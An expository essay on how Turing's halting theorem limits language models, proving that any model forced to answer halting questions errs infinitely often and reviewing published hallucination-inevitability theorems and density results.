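# Undecidable questions and language models: why a halting question forces a choice between refusing and guessing

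## Halting questions and the answers a model can give

A halting question asks whether a particular computer program, started on a particular input, will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing proved, in slightly different terms, that no mechanical procedure can answer every such question correctly. Computer scientists call this result the undecidability of the halting problem, a name that goes back to lectures Martin Davis gave in 1952. Programmers now ask language models (programs trained to continue text) about code, and some of their questions are halting questions, such as whether a loop will finish or a request can hang. Turing's theorem limits how good the answers can be, whatever the model's size or training.

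Two short programs show the range of difficulty. The first counts down from ten.

```
program A:
    n = 10
    while n > 0:
        n = n - 1
    stop
```

Program A halts after ten rounds. If someone changes the minus sign to a plus, n keeps growing and the program runs forever. A model should give the correct definite answer in both cases, and a reader can check each answer in a few seconds.

```
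program B:
    n = 4
    while n is the sum of two primes:
        n = n + 2
    stop
```

Each test in program B is finite, since only the primes below n matter. The program stops at the first even number that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in a 1742 letter to Leonhard Euler that no such number exists, so B runs forever if he was right and halts if he was wrong. In September 2026 the conjecture was still open. 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a proof by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra of a weaker statement: every even number above 2 is the sum of two whole numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count, so 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 qualifies, as does every prime. If that proof holds, a variant of program B that tests for two numbers of this looser kind runs forever, but whether B itself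 halts is still unknown.

What should a model say about B? One of the two definite answers is true. But without a proof or a completed run behind it, either answer is a guess, even if it later turns out right. The reply a model can stand behind is "I don't know", an abstention. (Some papers call this refusing, which in this setting has nothing to do with declining a harmful request.)

New mathematics could settle B, but no model can ever answer every halting question correctly. The proof needs only a few definitions.

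### Programs, deciders and lists

A program is a finite text of instructions that a machine can carry out without judgement. Turing's machine had an unlimited tape, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. In *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, Bédard (2025) defines such a machine as halting when it reaches a combination of internal state and scanned symbol for which it has no rule. The choice of machine hardly matters, because Python, C, the lambda calculus and Minecraft compute exactly the same functions on whole numbers as Turing's machines, provided that memory never runs out.

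A program halts on an input if it stops after finitely many steps. It is total if it halts on every input. A function is computable if some program computes it.

A decider for a family of yes-or-no questions is a program that always stops and gives the correct answer to every question in the family. The odd numbers, the primes and the powers of 17 all have deciders. A family without one is undecidable. A set has the weaker property of being computably enumerable if some program lists all its members and nothing else, in any order, possibly with repeats and possibly without ever finishing. Every set with a decider is computably enumerable, because a program can run the decider on 1, 2, 3 and so on, and print each number that gets a yes. The converse is false, and the standard counterexample is the set of program-and-input pairs that halt.

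Turing's theorem, in this vocabulary, is that the family of all halting questions is undecidable.

### A language model as a computable function

Applying the theorem to a language model requires a mathematical description of the model. After training, a model consists of a large table of numbers, called weights, and a recipe of ordinary arithmetic that turns a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The weights stay the same from one question to the next, so the model is a program. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines a language model as a computable function from an input text to a probability distribution over possible outputs.

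A model's probability distribution still has to be turned into an answer. Real systems usually draw their tokens at random, so the same question can get different replies at different times. Always taking the most probable token removes this randomness, as does fixing the random seed in advance. Shi and colleagues instead use a threshold in their proof. The answer is "halts" if the model gives "halts" a probability above 0.5, and "doesn't halt" otherwise. This rule leaves no room for abstaining, so a model that puts 90% of its probability on "I don't know" is counted as answering "doesn't halt".

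A model might also go on generating text forever. A small wrapper program can prevent this by cutting the model off after 100,000 tokens, looking for a final answer, and recording "I don't know" if it finds none. Together, the model and its wrapper form a total program, M. The exact limit doesn't matter, and it could grow with the length of the question, as long as a program can calculate it.

M can output only "halts", "runs forever" or "I don't know". Either of the first two is correct if it matches what the program does and wrong if it doesn't, while "I don't know" is an abstention. For halting questions, a wrong answer is a hallucination. A forced-answer model is an M whose wrapper blocks "I don't know", so every reply is either correct or a hallucination.

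Turing's theorem concerns programs of every length, so M still has to be idealised as accepting questions of every length, whereas an actual model has a fixed context window.

### The contrary program

The following program refutes the claim that M is a decider for halting questions. It takes the text of any program p as input and contains a complete copy of M, including its weights.

```
program C, with input p:
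1    answer = M("Does program p halt when run on input p?")
2    if answer is "halts":
3        loop forever
4    else:
5        stop
```

A program is text, so it can be given to itself as input; programmers routinely use a compiler to compile its own source code. Line 1 pastes p into a prompt and runs M on it. Because M is total, line 1 always finishes. Line 2 inspects the reply, and the remaining lines make C do the opposite of any definite answer.

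When C runs on its own text, the question in line 1 becomes "Does program C halt when run on input C?", which is about the run already under way. If M returns "halts", line 3 keeps C running forever, so the reply is false. If M returns "runs forever", C goes to line 5 and stops, so that reply is false too. The argument requires only that M is a program that always finishes. Every forced-answer model therefore gets at least one halting question wrong, and the five lines above show how to write that question.

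| M's reply about C run on C | What C then does | The reply was |
|---|---|---|
| "halts" | loops forever | wrong |
| "runs forever" | stops | wrong |
| "I don't know" | stops | an abstention, with nothing false in it |

The bottom row shows that a model that may abstain can avoid giving a false answer, though in that case M also failed to give the true one, "halts". Without the token limit, there would be one more possibility, that M never finishes line 1. C would then run forever, and M would never give the true answer, "runs forever". In both cases the user gets no answer, but a user who sees "I don't know" knows to stop waiting.

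Whether C halts has a definite answer, so C is not a paradox. M's weights are fixed, so its reply is fixed, and that reply determines what C does. Anyone who runs M on the question and sees its reply can say correctly whether C halts. A second model could do the same and be right about C every time, but it could not correctly answer the halting question about its own contrary program, which has the second model's weights in line 1.

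Bédard presents the proof using a table with all programs listed down the side and all inputs along the top. Each cell contains the result of running that program on that input, or a mark for "never stops". The contrary program reverses the halting behaviour along the diagonal, where each program runs on its own number. Since the contrary program is also in the list, the cell where its row crosses the diagonal would have to differ from itself. Georg Cantor had used the same device to show that no list of all the real numbers can exist. Programs can be listed because they are finite texts, so the assumption that fails here is that some program can work out, for every cell, whether the run stops.

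### What a run can confirm

C makes M fail on a question that someone built for that purpose. An asymmetry between the two definite answers causes a separate difficulty, which affects even programs that nobody designed to cause trouble.

If a program halts, running it will eventually show this, and anyone can check the result by running it again for the same number of steps. But as Bédard puts it, "no amount of waiting can confirm non-halting". Even after program B has run for a billion rounds without stopping, the next even number might still be the exception.

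This is why the halting pairs are computably enumerable. A first attempt at a listing program would run one pair after another, and it would get stuck at the first one that loops. The remedy is to take small turns:

```
for k = 1, 2, 3, ...:
    run each of the first k programs on each of the first k inputs, for k steps
    print every pair that has stopped
```

If program number i stops on input number j after t steps, the pair (i, j) appears in the list by the time k reaches the largest of i, j and t. A pair never appears if its program runs forever on its input.

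No program can print all the pairs that run forever and nothing else. If one could, we could answer any halting question by running it side by side with the program that lists the halting pairs. The pair in question would eventually appear in one of the two lists, and that list would give the answer. This procedure would always stop and always be right, so it would be a decider for halting questions, which C already rules out.

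A person or a model can still know that a particular program runs forever. The plus-sign version of program A does, and the reason can be explained in one sentence. Knowing this requires an argument about the code, because running the program can't show that it will never stop. The argument is easy to find for simple loops, but programs can loop in increasingly complicated ways, and no fixed method can identify every program that runs forever.

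The same asymmetry applies to a model's mistakes. If a model says that a program runs forever when it actually halts, running the program will eventually reveal the error, though this may take longer than any computer lasts. A false answer of "halts" is harder to detect, because running the program can never rule out that it will halt later. Only a proof that the program never halts can reveal that mistake.

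### One question, and all of them

Undecidability, in the sense of Turing's theorem, is a property of infinite families of questions, so the single question of whether a program like B halts cannot be undecidable, though people sometimes say it is. Suppose one model answers "halts" to everything and another answers "runs forever" to everything. One of them is correct about B, and that model is a decider for the family whose only member is this question, because it always stops and always gives the right answer. Nobody currently knows which model it is, but the definition of a decider does not require anyone to know.

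Any finite collection of halting questions is also decidable. Twenty halting questions have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible lists of answers, and one of those lists is entirely correct. A program that stores this list and looks up the answers is a decider for the twenty. Bédard makes the general point that every finite set is decidable, since an algorithm can include a list of the members. The difficulty arises when one fixed program must answer every halting question, because there are infinitely many. Each question has some model that answers it correctly, but the model may differ from question to question, and no single model answers all of them correctly.

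(Logicians also call a single statement undecidable when a particular system of axioms neither proves nor refutes it. That is a separate notion, relative to the chosen axioms, and a program can be troublesome in that way too.)

What people know about a single question can also change suddenly, as it did in November 2026 for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes. One can write a program that searches for a counterexample and halts exactly if the hypothesis is false. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026) reported that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof made with the company's model Claude. The proof came with 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves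 the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof's formal validity the next day, though wider acceptance among mathematicians was still to come. In October, "I don't know" was the sensible reply when asked whether the program halts. If the proof stands, there are now grounds for answering "runs forever", though the program's behaviour has not changed. Turing's theorem is unaffected, because no program can decide every halting question, whether or not this one is settled.

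### "Guess or refuse"

Shi and colleagues write that because no algorithm can settle every halting question, a model facing such questions is "forced to guess or refuse". This is about right for the whole family of questions, but it does not apply to every question separately. A competent model can work out the answer for Program A, for example, without guessing or refusing. A guess can also be correct. The contrary program shows that a model that must always answer will be wrong somewhere, but it does not show how well the model does on other questions.

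They also say that the choice inevitably leads to hallucination on an infinite subset of such problems. The claim that the subset is infinite rests on a further argument, that someone could build a halting decider from a model with only finitely many errors. Their theorem counts every refusal as a hallucination, as severe as a confident false answer. For a question with one true answer, it measures hallucination as −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the true answer. A question counts against the model when this number exceeds a threshold, which they set below ln 2 (about 0.69), so a model passes only if it gives the true answer a probability above one half. A model that replies "I don't know" with certainty has p = 0, so its score is infinite. If "hallucination" means a false definite answer, the theorem shows only that on infinitely many halting questions the model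 fails to favour the truth, either because it favours the wrong answer or because it declines to commit itself.

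## Why finitely many errors would yield a halting decider

The contrary program guarantees that a forced-answer model gets at least one halting question wrong. The developers could fix that error by adding a line to the wrapper that catches the question and returns the right answer, and they could fix any finite number of errors the same way. If the model made only finitely many errors, these fixes would therefore turn it into a decider for all halting questions. Since no such decider can exist, the model must get infinitely many halting questions wrong.

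### The finite table

Let M be a forced-answer model, and suppose the question is always worded the same way, so that each program and input give exactly one prompt. Otherwise one difficult program could produce infinitely many failures, one for each phrasing of the question.

Suppose M is wrong on only k questions. Each of them has a true answer, so there is a table with k rows that lists these questions with their true answers. Put the table in front of the model:

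```
program D, with question q:
1    if q is in the table:
2        return the answer stored there
3    else:
4        return M(q)
```

D always finishes, since line 1 compares q with k stored texts and M is total. D is also always right, because the table holds the true answer to every question in it and M makes no mistakes on the rest. So D is a decider for halting questions, which Turing's theorem shows is impossible. M must therefore be wrong on infinitely many questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly the same proof.

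The same reasoning also gives a direct proof. From any finite table of true answers, we can build D, and then build the contrary program for D. D answers the halting question about that program incorrectly. Every answer in the table is true, so the question can't be in the table, and D must have passed it on to M. M is therefore wrong on a question outside the table, so no finite table can cover all of M's errors.

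The argument applies to any undecidable family of yes-or-no questions, not only halting. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) treats it as standard background that a computable system limited to "yes" and "no" must be wrong somewhere on such a family. The table argument shows that the system must be wrong infinitely often.

### A table that nobody can fill in

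Suppose someone claims that M answers every halting question correctly, with three possible exceptions: program A from the previous section, which counts down from ten; the version of A with a plus sign; and program B, which searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture.

| Program | M's answer | True answer, for the table |
|---|---|---|
| A | "runs forever" | "halts" |
| A with a plus sign | "halts" | "runs forever" |
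| B | "halts" | unknown |

When the input is A, D finds it in the table and returns "halts", which corrects M's error. When the input is a program that isn't in the table, D returns whatever M returns. Nobody knows the correct entry for B, so we write two versions of D that differ only in that entry. The version with "halts" is right about every halting question if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and the version with "runs forever" is right about every one if the conjecture is true. One of them is therefore a halting decider, although nobody yet knows which. Turing's theorem rules out all deciders, including ones nobody can identify, so the claim about M is false, and we can refute it without settling Goldbach's conjecture.

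Nobody needs to know which questions belong in the table either, or how many there are. Every finite table gives its own version of D. If M had only finitely many errors, one of these versions would be a decider, and that is all the proof uses. (A developer who wants to repair an actual model is in a different position, since a repair does require the true answers.)

### Wrong answers plus abstentions

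The proof still works if M can also answer "I don't know". The table then needs a row for every question on which M does not give the true answer, whether it gives the false one or abstains. If there were only finitely many such questions, D would again return a correct, definite answer to every question.

W is the set of halting questions that M answers wrongly, and R is the set on which it abstains. Together, W and R contain infinitely many questions, so M is wrong infinitely often, abstains infinitely often, or both. This is the exact form of the choice between guessing and refusing. The proof doesn't determine which of these happens, as three very simple systems show.

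| System | Wrong answers (W) | Abstentions (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the program for a million steps; answers "halts" if it stopped, otherwise "I don't know" | none | infinitely many |
| Runs the program for a million steps; answers "halts" if it stopped, otherwise "runs forever" | infinitely many | none |
| Always answers "I don't know" | none | every question |

The second system is wrong about every program that stops after more than a million steps, and there are infinitely many of those.

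A lookup table of correct answers can also remove one kind of failure, wrong answers or refusals, if there are finitely many of that kind. If the set W of wrongly answered questions is finite, a table for W makes the model sound, meaning that it never gives a wrong answer, and the set R of refused questions must then be infinite. If R is finite, a table for R produces a forced-answer model, and W must be infinite. So a developer who wants at most a million refusals over all possible halting questions has to accept infinitely many wrong answers.

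Imamura distinguishes abstention, an explicit output, from non-termination, where the system never replies. The distinction matters once a model samples its answers, but not for this count, because the table can also hold the questions on which a model never finishes.

### An endless list of failures

The table proof establishes that the failures are infinite in number but doesn't name them. For a forced-answer model we can write down infinitely many by adding useless code to the contrary program. For each whole number n, let C_n be this program:

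```
program C_n, with input p:
    x = 0          (this line appears n times; nothing uses x)
    answer = M("Does program p halt when run on input p?")
    if answer is "halts":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

C_0 is the original contrary program, C_1 adds one inert line, C_2 adds two, and so on. They behave identically on any given input, but their texts differ, so "Does C_n halt when run on C_n?" is a different question for each n. M may answer "halts" for C_3 and "runs forever" for C_4, but it is wrong on every question in the list, because C_n, when run on its own text, gives M that same question and then does the opposite of M's answer. If M may abstain, it either abstains or is wrong on each question.

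As with C, anyone can answer these questions by running M and reversing its answer, so there is a decider for the whole list. M could therefore be repaired with a rule that recognises all the padded programs and reverses M's answer on them. Unlike a finite table, this rule would fix infinitely many errors at once. But M together with the rule is a new model, and its own contrary program, padded in the same way, gives a new infinite list of failures.

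More generally, suppose one program could recognise a set of questions that includes all of M's failures, and another could answer every question in that set correctly. Putting these two programs in front of M, in place of the table, would produce a halting decider. So no repair of this kind can correct all of M's failures, even if it covers infinitely many questions.

### Sampled answers

So far we have assumed that M always gives the same reply to the same question. A model that samples its replies instead gives each possible answer with some probability, for example 60% for "halts", 10% for "runs forever" and 30% for "I don't know". We therefore need to define what counts as a failure for such a model.

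The score −ln p that Shi and colleagues use, where p is the model's probability for the true answer, comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly a probability distribution Q matches a distribution P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) ), summed over all outputs y.

Here P is the truth and Q is the model. Since P gives probability 1 to the true answer and 0 to everything else, only the term −ln p remains.

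| Probability p of the true answer | Score −ln p |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 (= ln 2) |
| 0.1 | 2.303 |
| 0 | infinite |

Their Theorem 2.5 states that any model has "significant" hallucination, by this measure, on infinitely many inputs. The proof uses the finite table again. Suppose the score exceeds a threshold τ, with τ below ln 2, on only finitely many programs. The table stores the true answers for those. For every other program, −ln p is at most τ, so the true answer's probability p is at least e^(−τ), which is more than one half. Only one answer can have more than half of the probability, so a decider can look up the exceptions in the table and return that answer for every other program.

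The theorem requires τ to be below ln 2, a condition that appears only in the proof. A program that ignores the question and tosses a fair coin between "halts" and "runs forever" scores exactly ln 2 on every halting question. If τ were ln 2 or higher, this program would never exceed the threshold, and the theorem would be false. The program fails every question when τ is even slightly lower, although it has an even chance of answering each one correctly.

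The decider must find the answer with more than half of the probability, but a model can express "halts" in many different texts, some of them very long. Farhat and Didehvar (2026), in *What Can Postselection on Halting Decide?*, mention a search that works for any program that tosses coins. The search follows every possible sequence of random choices a little further each round and keeps a running total of the probability of the finished runs for each answer. For example, if the true answer is "halts", with probability 0.6, its total might rise from 0.31 to 0.44 and then to 0.52 as longer runs finish. The search can then stop, because less than half of the probability remains and "runs forever" can no longer overtake. If the true answer has more than half of the probability, its total must eventually pass one half, so the search ends and returns the right answer.

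Together with the table, this proves the theorem for sampled answers. On infinitely many halting questions, a model gives the true answer with probability at most one half.

A stronger result holds for a model with a token limit. Such a model can produce only finitely many texts, so a program could in principle compute the exact probability of each answer, though the number of texts is astronomical. A decider could then use any lead of the true answer over the false one, however small. Suppose a model abstains 98% of the time, gives the true answer 1.5% of the time and the false one 0.5% of the time. If it did this on all but finitely many halting questions, a program could find the true answers by comparing the two smaller probabilities. So on infinitely many questions, the true answer is no more likely than the false one. The two are equally likely if, for example, the model always abstains.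 Asking the model the same question a thousand times and taking the most common definite answer doesn't remove this limit.

The limit on the length of the reply matters here. Farhat and Didehvar begin with a program that tosses two fair coins. If both land tails, it answers that the given program runs forever. Otherwise, it runs the given program and answers "halts" if that program stops.

| The given program | Answers "halts" | Answers "runs forever" | Never answers |
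|---|---|---|---|
| halts | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| runs forever | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Among the runs that produce an answer, the true answer is always the more common one. This doesn't contradict Turing's theorem, because someone waiting for a reply can't tell whether it is late or will never come. Counting only the runs that finish requires knowing which runs finish, which is itself a halting question. For programs that run forever, the true answer has a total probability of only one quarter, so a search for an answer with a probability above one half never ends. If a time limit turns late replies into "I don't know", the false answer "runs forever" becomes more common than the true one for every program that halts after the limit.

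### How the published theorems mark a refusal

Because a certain refusal gets an infinite score, Theorem 2.5 of Shi and colleagues counts W and R together, in a probabilistic form.

Their paper defines another measure, in which each question has a set of acceptable outputs and hallucination is the total probability of all outputs outside that set. If the set for each halting question contains only the true answer, a model that always abstains scores 1, the worst possible score. If the set also contains "I don't know", the same model scores 0 on every question, and no proof could show that it hallucinates even once. The result depends on whether "I don't know" counts as acceptable, which computability theory doesn't determine.

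*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) assigns each input a set of acceptable replies. One acceptable reply, for example, would be that the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. Theorem 8 of the paper states that the acceptable sets can be chosen, with none of them empty, so that every language model fails on infinitely many inputs. For example, if only the true answer to each halting question is acceptable, and any reply to other inputs is acceptable, then every model fails infinitely often, by the finite-table argument. But if "I don't know" is also acceptable for each halting question, a model that always abstains never fails. Theorem 8 therefore proves that some marking scheme makes every model fail infinitely often, but not that anyone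 should use that scheme.

Mohsin and colleagues avoid the problem in their Theorem 3 by allowing only the outputs 1 and 0, so every failure is a false answer, as it is for the forced-answer models above. But they introduce the theorem with the stronger claim that "refusing to answer reveals incompleteness, while attempting an answer inevitably leads to hallucination". The theorem has no output for refusing, and the dilemma applies to the whole family of questions rather than to each one. Imamura's definition is the clearest of these here, because it counts only an incorrect definite answer as a hallucination.

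### Truths built to contradict the models

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves the best-known theorem in this area by diagonalization, without using the halting problem. It starts with a list of models, M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, that some program can generate. The list includes every stage of each model's training. The paper also lists all possible inputs, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines a "ground truth" f in which the correct output for s₀ differs from M₀'s output, the correct output for s₁ differs from M₁'s, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong at least once.

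To get infinitely many errors, the proof chooses a correct output for each input s_i that differs from the outputs of every model from M₀ to M_i, which is possible because there are always enough texts to choose from. Model M_k is then wrong on every input from s_k onwards, so it can be right on at most k inputs.

Mohsin and colleagues try to prove a similar theorem by contradicting one model at a time. On input number k, they reverse the output of model number k mod (k + 1). But dividing k by k + 1 always leaves a remainder of k, so the construction contradicts each model only once, and the proof fails as printed. The theorem is still true, and the proof can be repaired by going through the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which returns to each model infinitely often. This order works even when the only outputs are "yes" and "no". The construction of Xu and colleagues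 would fail in that case, because there is no third answer to use when two models disagree.

These truths are very artificial. Suppose input number 5 is "What is the capital of France?" and model number 5 answers "Paris". Then f assigns some other text to this question as its only correct answer. Xu and colleagues allow this because any computable function can be the truth in their formal world. They ask whether one fixed training procedure could, for every computable truth, eventually produce a model that makes no mistakes. None can, and this is a limit on learning from examples. A finite number of examples is always compatible with many different truths, so the examples can't establish which one the examiner has in mind. Halting questions don't have this ambiguity, since the program and its input determine the answer.

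The two arguments also differ in whether the model or the truth is fixed first. Xu and colleagues start with a model, or a list of models, and construct a truth f that it gets wrong. Since f is computable, some program not on the list computes it, and that program, considered as a model, makes no errors about f. In the halting argument, the truth is fixed first, and every possible model gets it wrong infinitely often. No computable truth has this property. Imamura therefore asks readers to keep the result of Xu and colleagues separate from the halting argument.

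By Xu and colleagues' formal definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of training, it produces at least one output that differs from the truth. "I don't know" counts as an output like any other, so a model that always gives this reply hallucinates unless "I don't know" is the true output for every input. Yet they write in their discussion that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, which fits a narrower meaning of hallucination, a false definite answer, but not their own definition. They also write, correctly, that a model that answers even one question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world, but that world may be one where Paris isn't the capital of France. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) accepts their theorems as formally valid but criticises the definitions as too restrictive to capture hallucination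 in practice.

One of the hallucination-prone problems on their list, entailment in first-order logic, does resemble halting. The problem is to decide whether one logical formula follows from another. It is undecidable, so the finite-table argument applies to it directly, without a specially constructed truth.

### From undecidable problems to every stage of a model

*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024) claims much more than any of these theorems. It says that hallucination has a non-zero probability at every stage of a model's work: the training data, the retrieval of facts, the interpretation of the prompt, the generation of text and the checking of the result. Much of the paper's case infers from the undecidability of some problem that a model will make mistakes at the corresponding stage. The finite table shows that this inference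 holds only if the model actually has to answer an undecidable family of questions at that stage.

Their argument about retrieval doesn't meet this requirement. They model finding a particular fact, the "needle" in a haystack, as deciding whether a Turing machine T accepts only the text c, where accepting a text means stopping on it with a "yes". They claim that a decider for this question would also solve a known undecidable problem, whether a given machine T accepts a given text x, by checking whether T accepts only x. But if T accepts both x and some other text, their procedure returns "no" when the correct answer is "yes".

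This gap is easy to close. Given T and x, we can build a new machine that rejects every text except c, and on c runs T on x and accepts if T does. The new machine accepts only c exactly when T accepts x, so whether a machine accepts only c is undecidable. The more serious problem is the connection with retrieval. The repaired proof concerns a program that receives an arbitrary machine and must predict which texts it accepts. A retrieval system searches a finite collection, and it could look at every item. It may well return the wrong one, perhaps because its similarity measure is poor, but undecidability doesn't explain that. Banerjee and colleagues base their claim about interpreting prompts on the same question about machines, so the same objection applies.

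The argument about text generation is that whether a language model will stop generating is undecidable, so the model can't predict what it will generate, so it can generate anything at all, including falsehoods. But unpredictable output doesn't imply that a model can generate anything at all, as a two-line program shows.

```
program R, with input p:
    run p
    print "The program halted."
```

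No decider can predict, for every p, whether R will ever print its sentence. But R prints no other sentence, and it never prints this one when it is false. So a program can be perfectly truthful even when no decider can predict whether it halts. The argument also fails at its first step for a model with a token limit, because such a model always stops.

In two other places the conclusion comes mostly from a broad definition of hallucination. To show that training data can't prevent hallucination, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a model says there are true facts outside its training data. If this is false, the model has hallucinated, but they also count it as a hallucination if it is true, because nothing in the training data can verify it. In their argument about fact-checking, they count any output that differs from an ideal model's by even one character as a hallucination, which would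 include a correct paraphrase.

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a later survey, applies the same reasoning. It says an ideal model would need to understand the query, know the boundaries of its knowledge and choose the best response. It concludes that undecidability constrains all three and that hallucination is therefore inevitable. It also describes undecidable statements as neither provable nor disprovable, and infers that no computational model can answer them correctly by predefined rules. This inference confuses a single statement with an infinite family of questions, and only an infinite family can lack a decider.

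The halting result extends to another task if a program can translate every halting question into an instance of that task with the same answer. Mohsin and colleagues give three examples of requests to which they think the result extends. It does extend to "Will this loop terminate?", asked of loops in general, because a loop can contain any program. It also extends to "Does this axiom set entail a contradiction?", because a program can turn the description of any computation into axioms that are contradictory exactly when the computation halts. The third request, "Generate a sentence you cannot generate", is different because it has no true answer that a better model could have given. No system can carry it out, and the accurate reply is to say so.

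## How often the errors must occur, and whether finite inputs remove them

A model can fail on infinitely many halting questions and still fail very rarely. The square numbers are also infinite in number, yet they thin out: there are 10 squares among the first 100 whole numbers (10%), 1,000 among the first million (0.1%) and a million among the first trillion (0.0001%). Because this share tends to zero, mathematicians say that the squares have asymptotic density zero. For a set B of programs, the definition is

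μ(B) = the limit of |B ∩ Pₙ| / |Pₙ| as n grows,

where Pₙ is the set of all programs of size n and the bars mean "number of members". Some sets have no density, because the share keeps fluctuating.

The padded contrary programs have density zero, because there is at most one of each length, while the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. They show that there are infinitely many failures, but not whether failures are common. Different ways of counting programs give opposite answers to that question.

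### Machines that fall off the tape

Under one way of counting programs, almost all halting questions are easy. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, use Turing machines whose tape has a left edge and continues forever to the right. A program with n states is a table with 2n entries, one for each combination of a state and a scanned symbol (0 or 1). Each entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, which may be a special halt state. This gives 4(n + 1) choices per entry and (4(n + 1))²ⁿ programs, or 20,736 when n = 2. If the head tries to move left from the first cell, it falls off the tape and the computation ends, but they do not count this as halting.

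One procedure runs a program on a blank tape for at most n steps. If the machine halts or falls off the tape before it returns to an earlier state, the procedure gives the corresponding answer. Otherwise it abstains. It is fast and never wrong, and the share of programs it can answer tends to 100%.

The proof treats the head as a random walker. Whenever a machine enters a state for the first time, exactly half of the tables that agree with the run so far send the head left, and the rest send it right. A walker who starts at the edge and tosses a fair coin for each step has a 50% chance of falling off at the first step, 62.5% within three steps, about 92% within a hundred and about 99.2% within ten thousand. George Pólya proved in 1921 that the probability tends to 1 as the number of steps grows. The comparison fails once the machine revisits a state, but large machines rarely do this early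 on. With a million states, the chance of a repeat within a hundred steps is about 0.5%.

So almost every large program of this kind falls off the tape before it halts or repeats a state. A forced-answer model that always replied "doesn't halt" would also be right on a set of density one. If falling off counted as halting, so would a model that always replied "halts".

The theorem has little bearing on useful programs, because a typical machine in this count runs off the edge of the tape after using only a few of its entries, whereas people write programs to do something. Hamkins and Miasnikov give a similar example with C++. Far more texts contain syntax errors than compile, so if every text counted as a program, almost every program would be trivial. They also call it unsatisfactory that their proof depends on the tape having an edge. Without one, they can settle only about 13.5% of programs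 (1/e²), namely those with no entry that leads to the halt state. In 2015 it was still an open question whether some procedure can settle almost all programs on such a tape.

### Languages that waste few programs

In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) avoid such trivial majorities by restricting the programming language. Their programs are strings of bits that take no input. They call a language optimal if, compared with any other language, it needs at most a constant number of extra bits to produce any text. If another language can produce a text with a 500-bit program, an optimal language can do it with at most 500 + c bits, where c is the same for every text. A language is effectively optimal if, for any other language, a program that always finishes can translate that language's programs into it, again adding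 at most a constant number of bits.

Bienvenu and colleagues count a false answer, an abstention or an endless wait as a failure, and study the share of failures among all programs of up to n bits.

| Systems | What happens to the share of failures as n grows |
|---|---|
| Any single system | It eventually stays above some positive number, which may differ from system to system |
| All systems together | There is one positive number ε such that every system's share reaches ε, or comes as close to it as one likes, at infinitely many lengths |
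| The best system for a chosen target | However small the target, some system gets below it at infinitely many lengths |
| Systems that are never wrong | In some optimal languages they can also get below any target at infinitely many lengths, but in effectively optimal languages they can't |

The results in the first two rows also hold for systems that toss coins, so they apply to models that sample their answers.

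The proof uses Hₙ, the number of programs of up to n bits that halt. Anyone who knows Hₙ can run all these programs in turns until Hₙ of them have stopped, and the others will never stop. The first string that none of the stopped programs printed therefore has no program of n bits or fewer. But it can be found from n and Hₙ, so Hₙ must contain about n bits of information. Suppose a system fails on a share of only 2⁻ᵈ of the programs. Counting its "halts" answers gives Hₙ with an error of roughly 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ at most, and correcting this error takes about n − d bits. The system's own text must supply the remaining d bits, apart from small corrections. Since that text has a fixed length, d can't grow without limit, and the share of failures can't tend to zero.

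The same calculation gives only a weak guarantee for a large system. If the system's text is L bits long, the proof shows only that the share of failures can't fall much below 2⁻ᴸ, which is far too small to observe when L is in the billions. The number ε in the second row doesn't depend on the system, but the proof guarantees such failures only at lengths n whose binary digits begin with a program for the system. Those lengths are around 2ᴸ bits or more, longer than any program anyone will ever ask about.

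For systems that are never wrong, Bienvenu and colleagues follow an argument from Nancy Lynch's 1974 work. A text is compressible, in this argument, if a program less than half its length outputs it. Very few texts are compressible, but a system that is never wrong can identify only finitely many incompressible ones. If it could identify infinitely many, "the first text longer than a billion bits that the system calls incompressible" would be a short description of a text that has no short description. An effectively optimal language can turn each question "Is this text compressible?" into a halting question that is only, for example, ten bits longer. These questions then make up about one in a thousand of all halting questions, and the system has to leave almost all of them unanswered.

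### "Most programs stop quickly or never halt"

Despite its title, Calude and Stay's *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* does not contradict these results. It shows how to compute, for any chosen k, a time T such that a program of N bits that is still running at T has a probability below 2⁻ᵏ of ever halting. This does not imply that only a share of 2⁻ᵏ of the programs halt after T. If it did, a system could run each program until T and then answer "runs forever", and its share of errors would stay below 2⁻ᵏ at every length. Bienvenu and colleagues rule this out for optimal languages once k is large enough. They also show that the waiting time needed to get the share of programs that halt later down to 2⁻ᵏ grows faster than any computable function of k.

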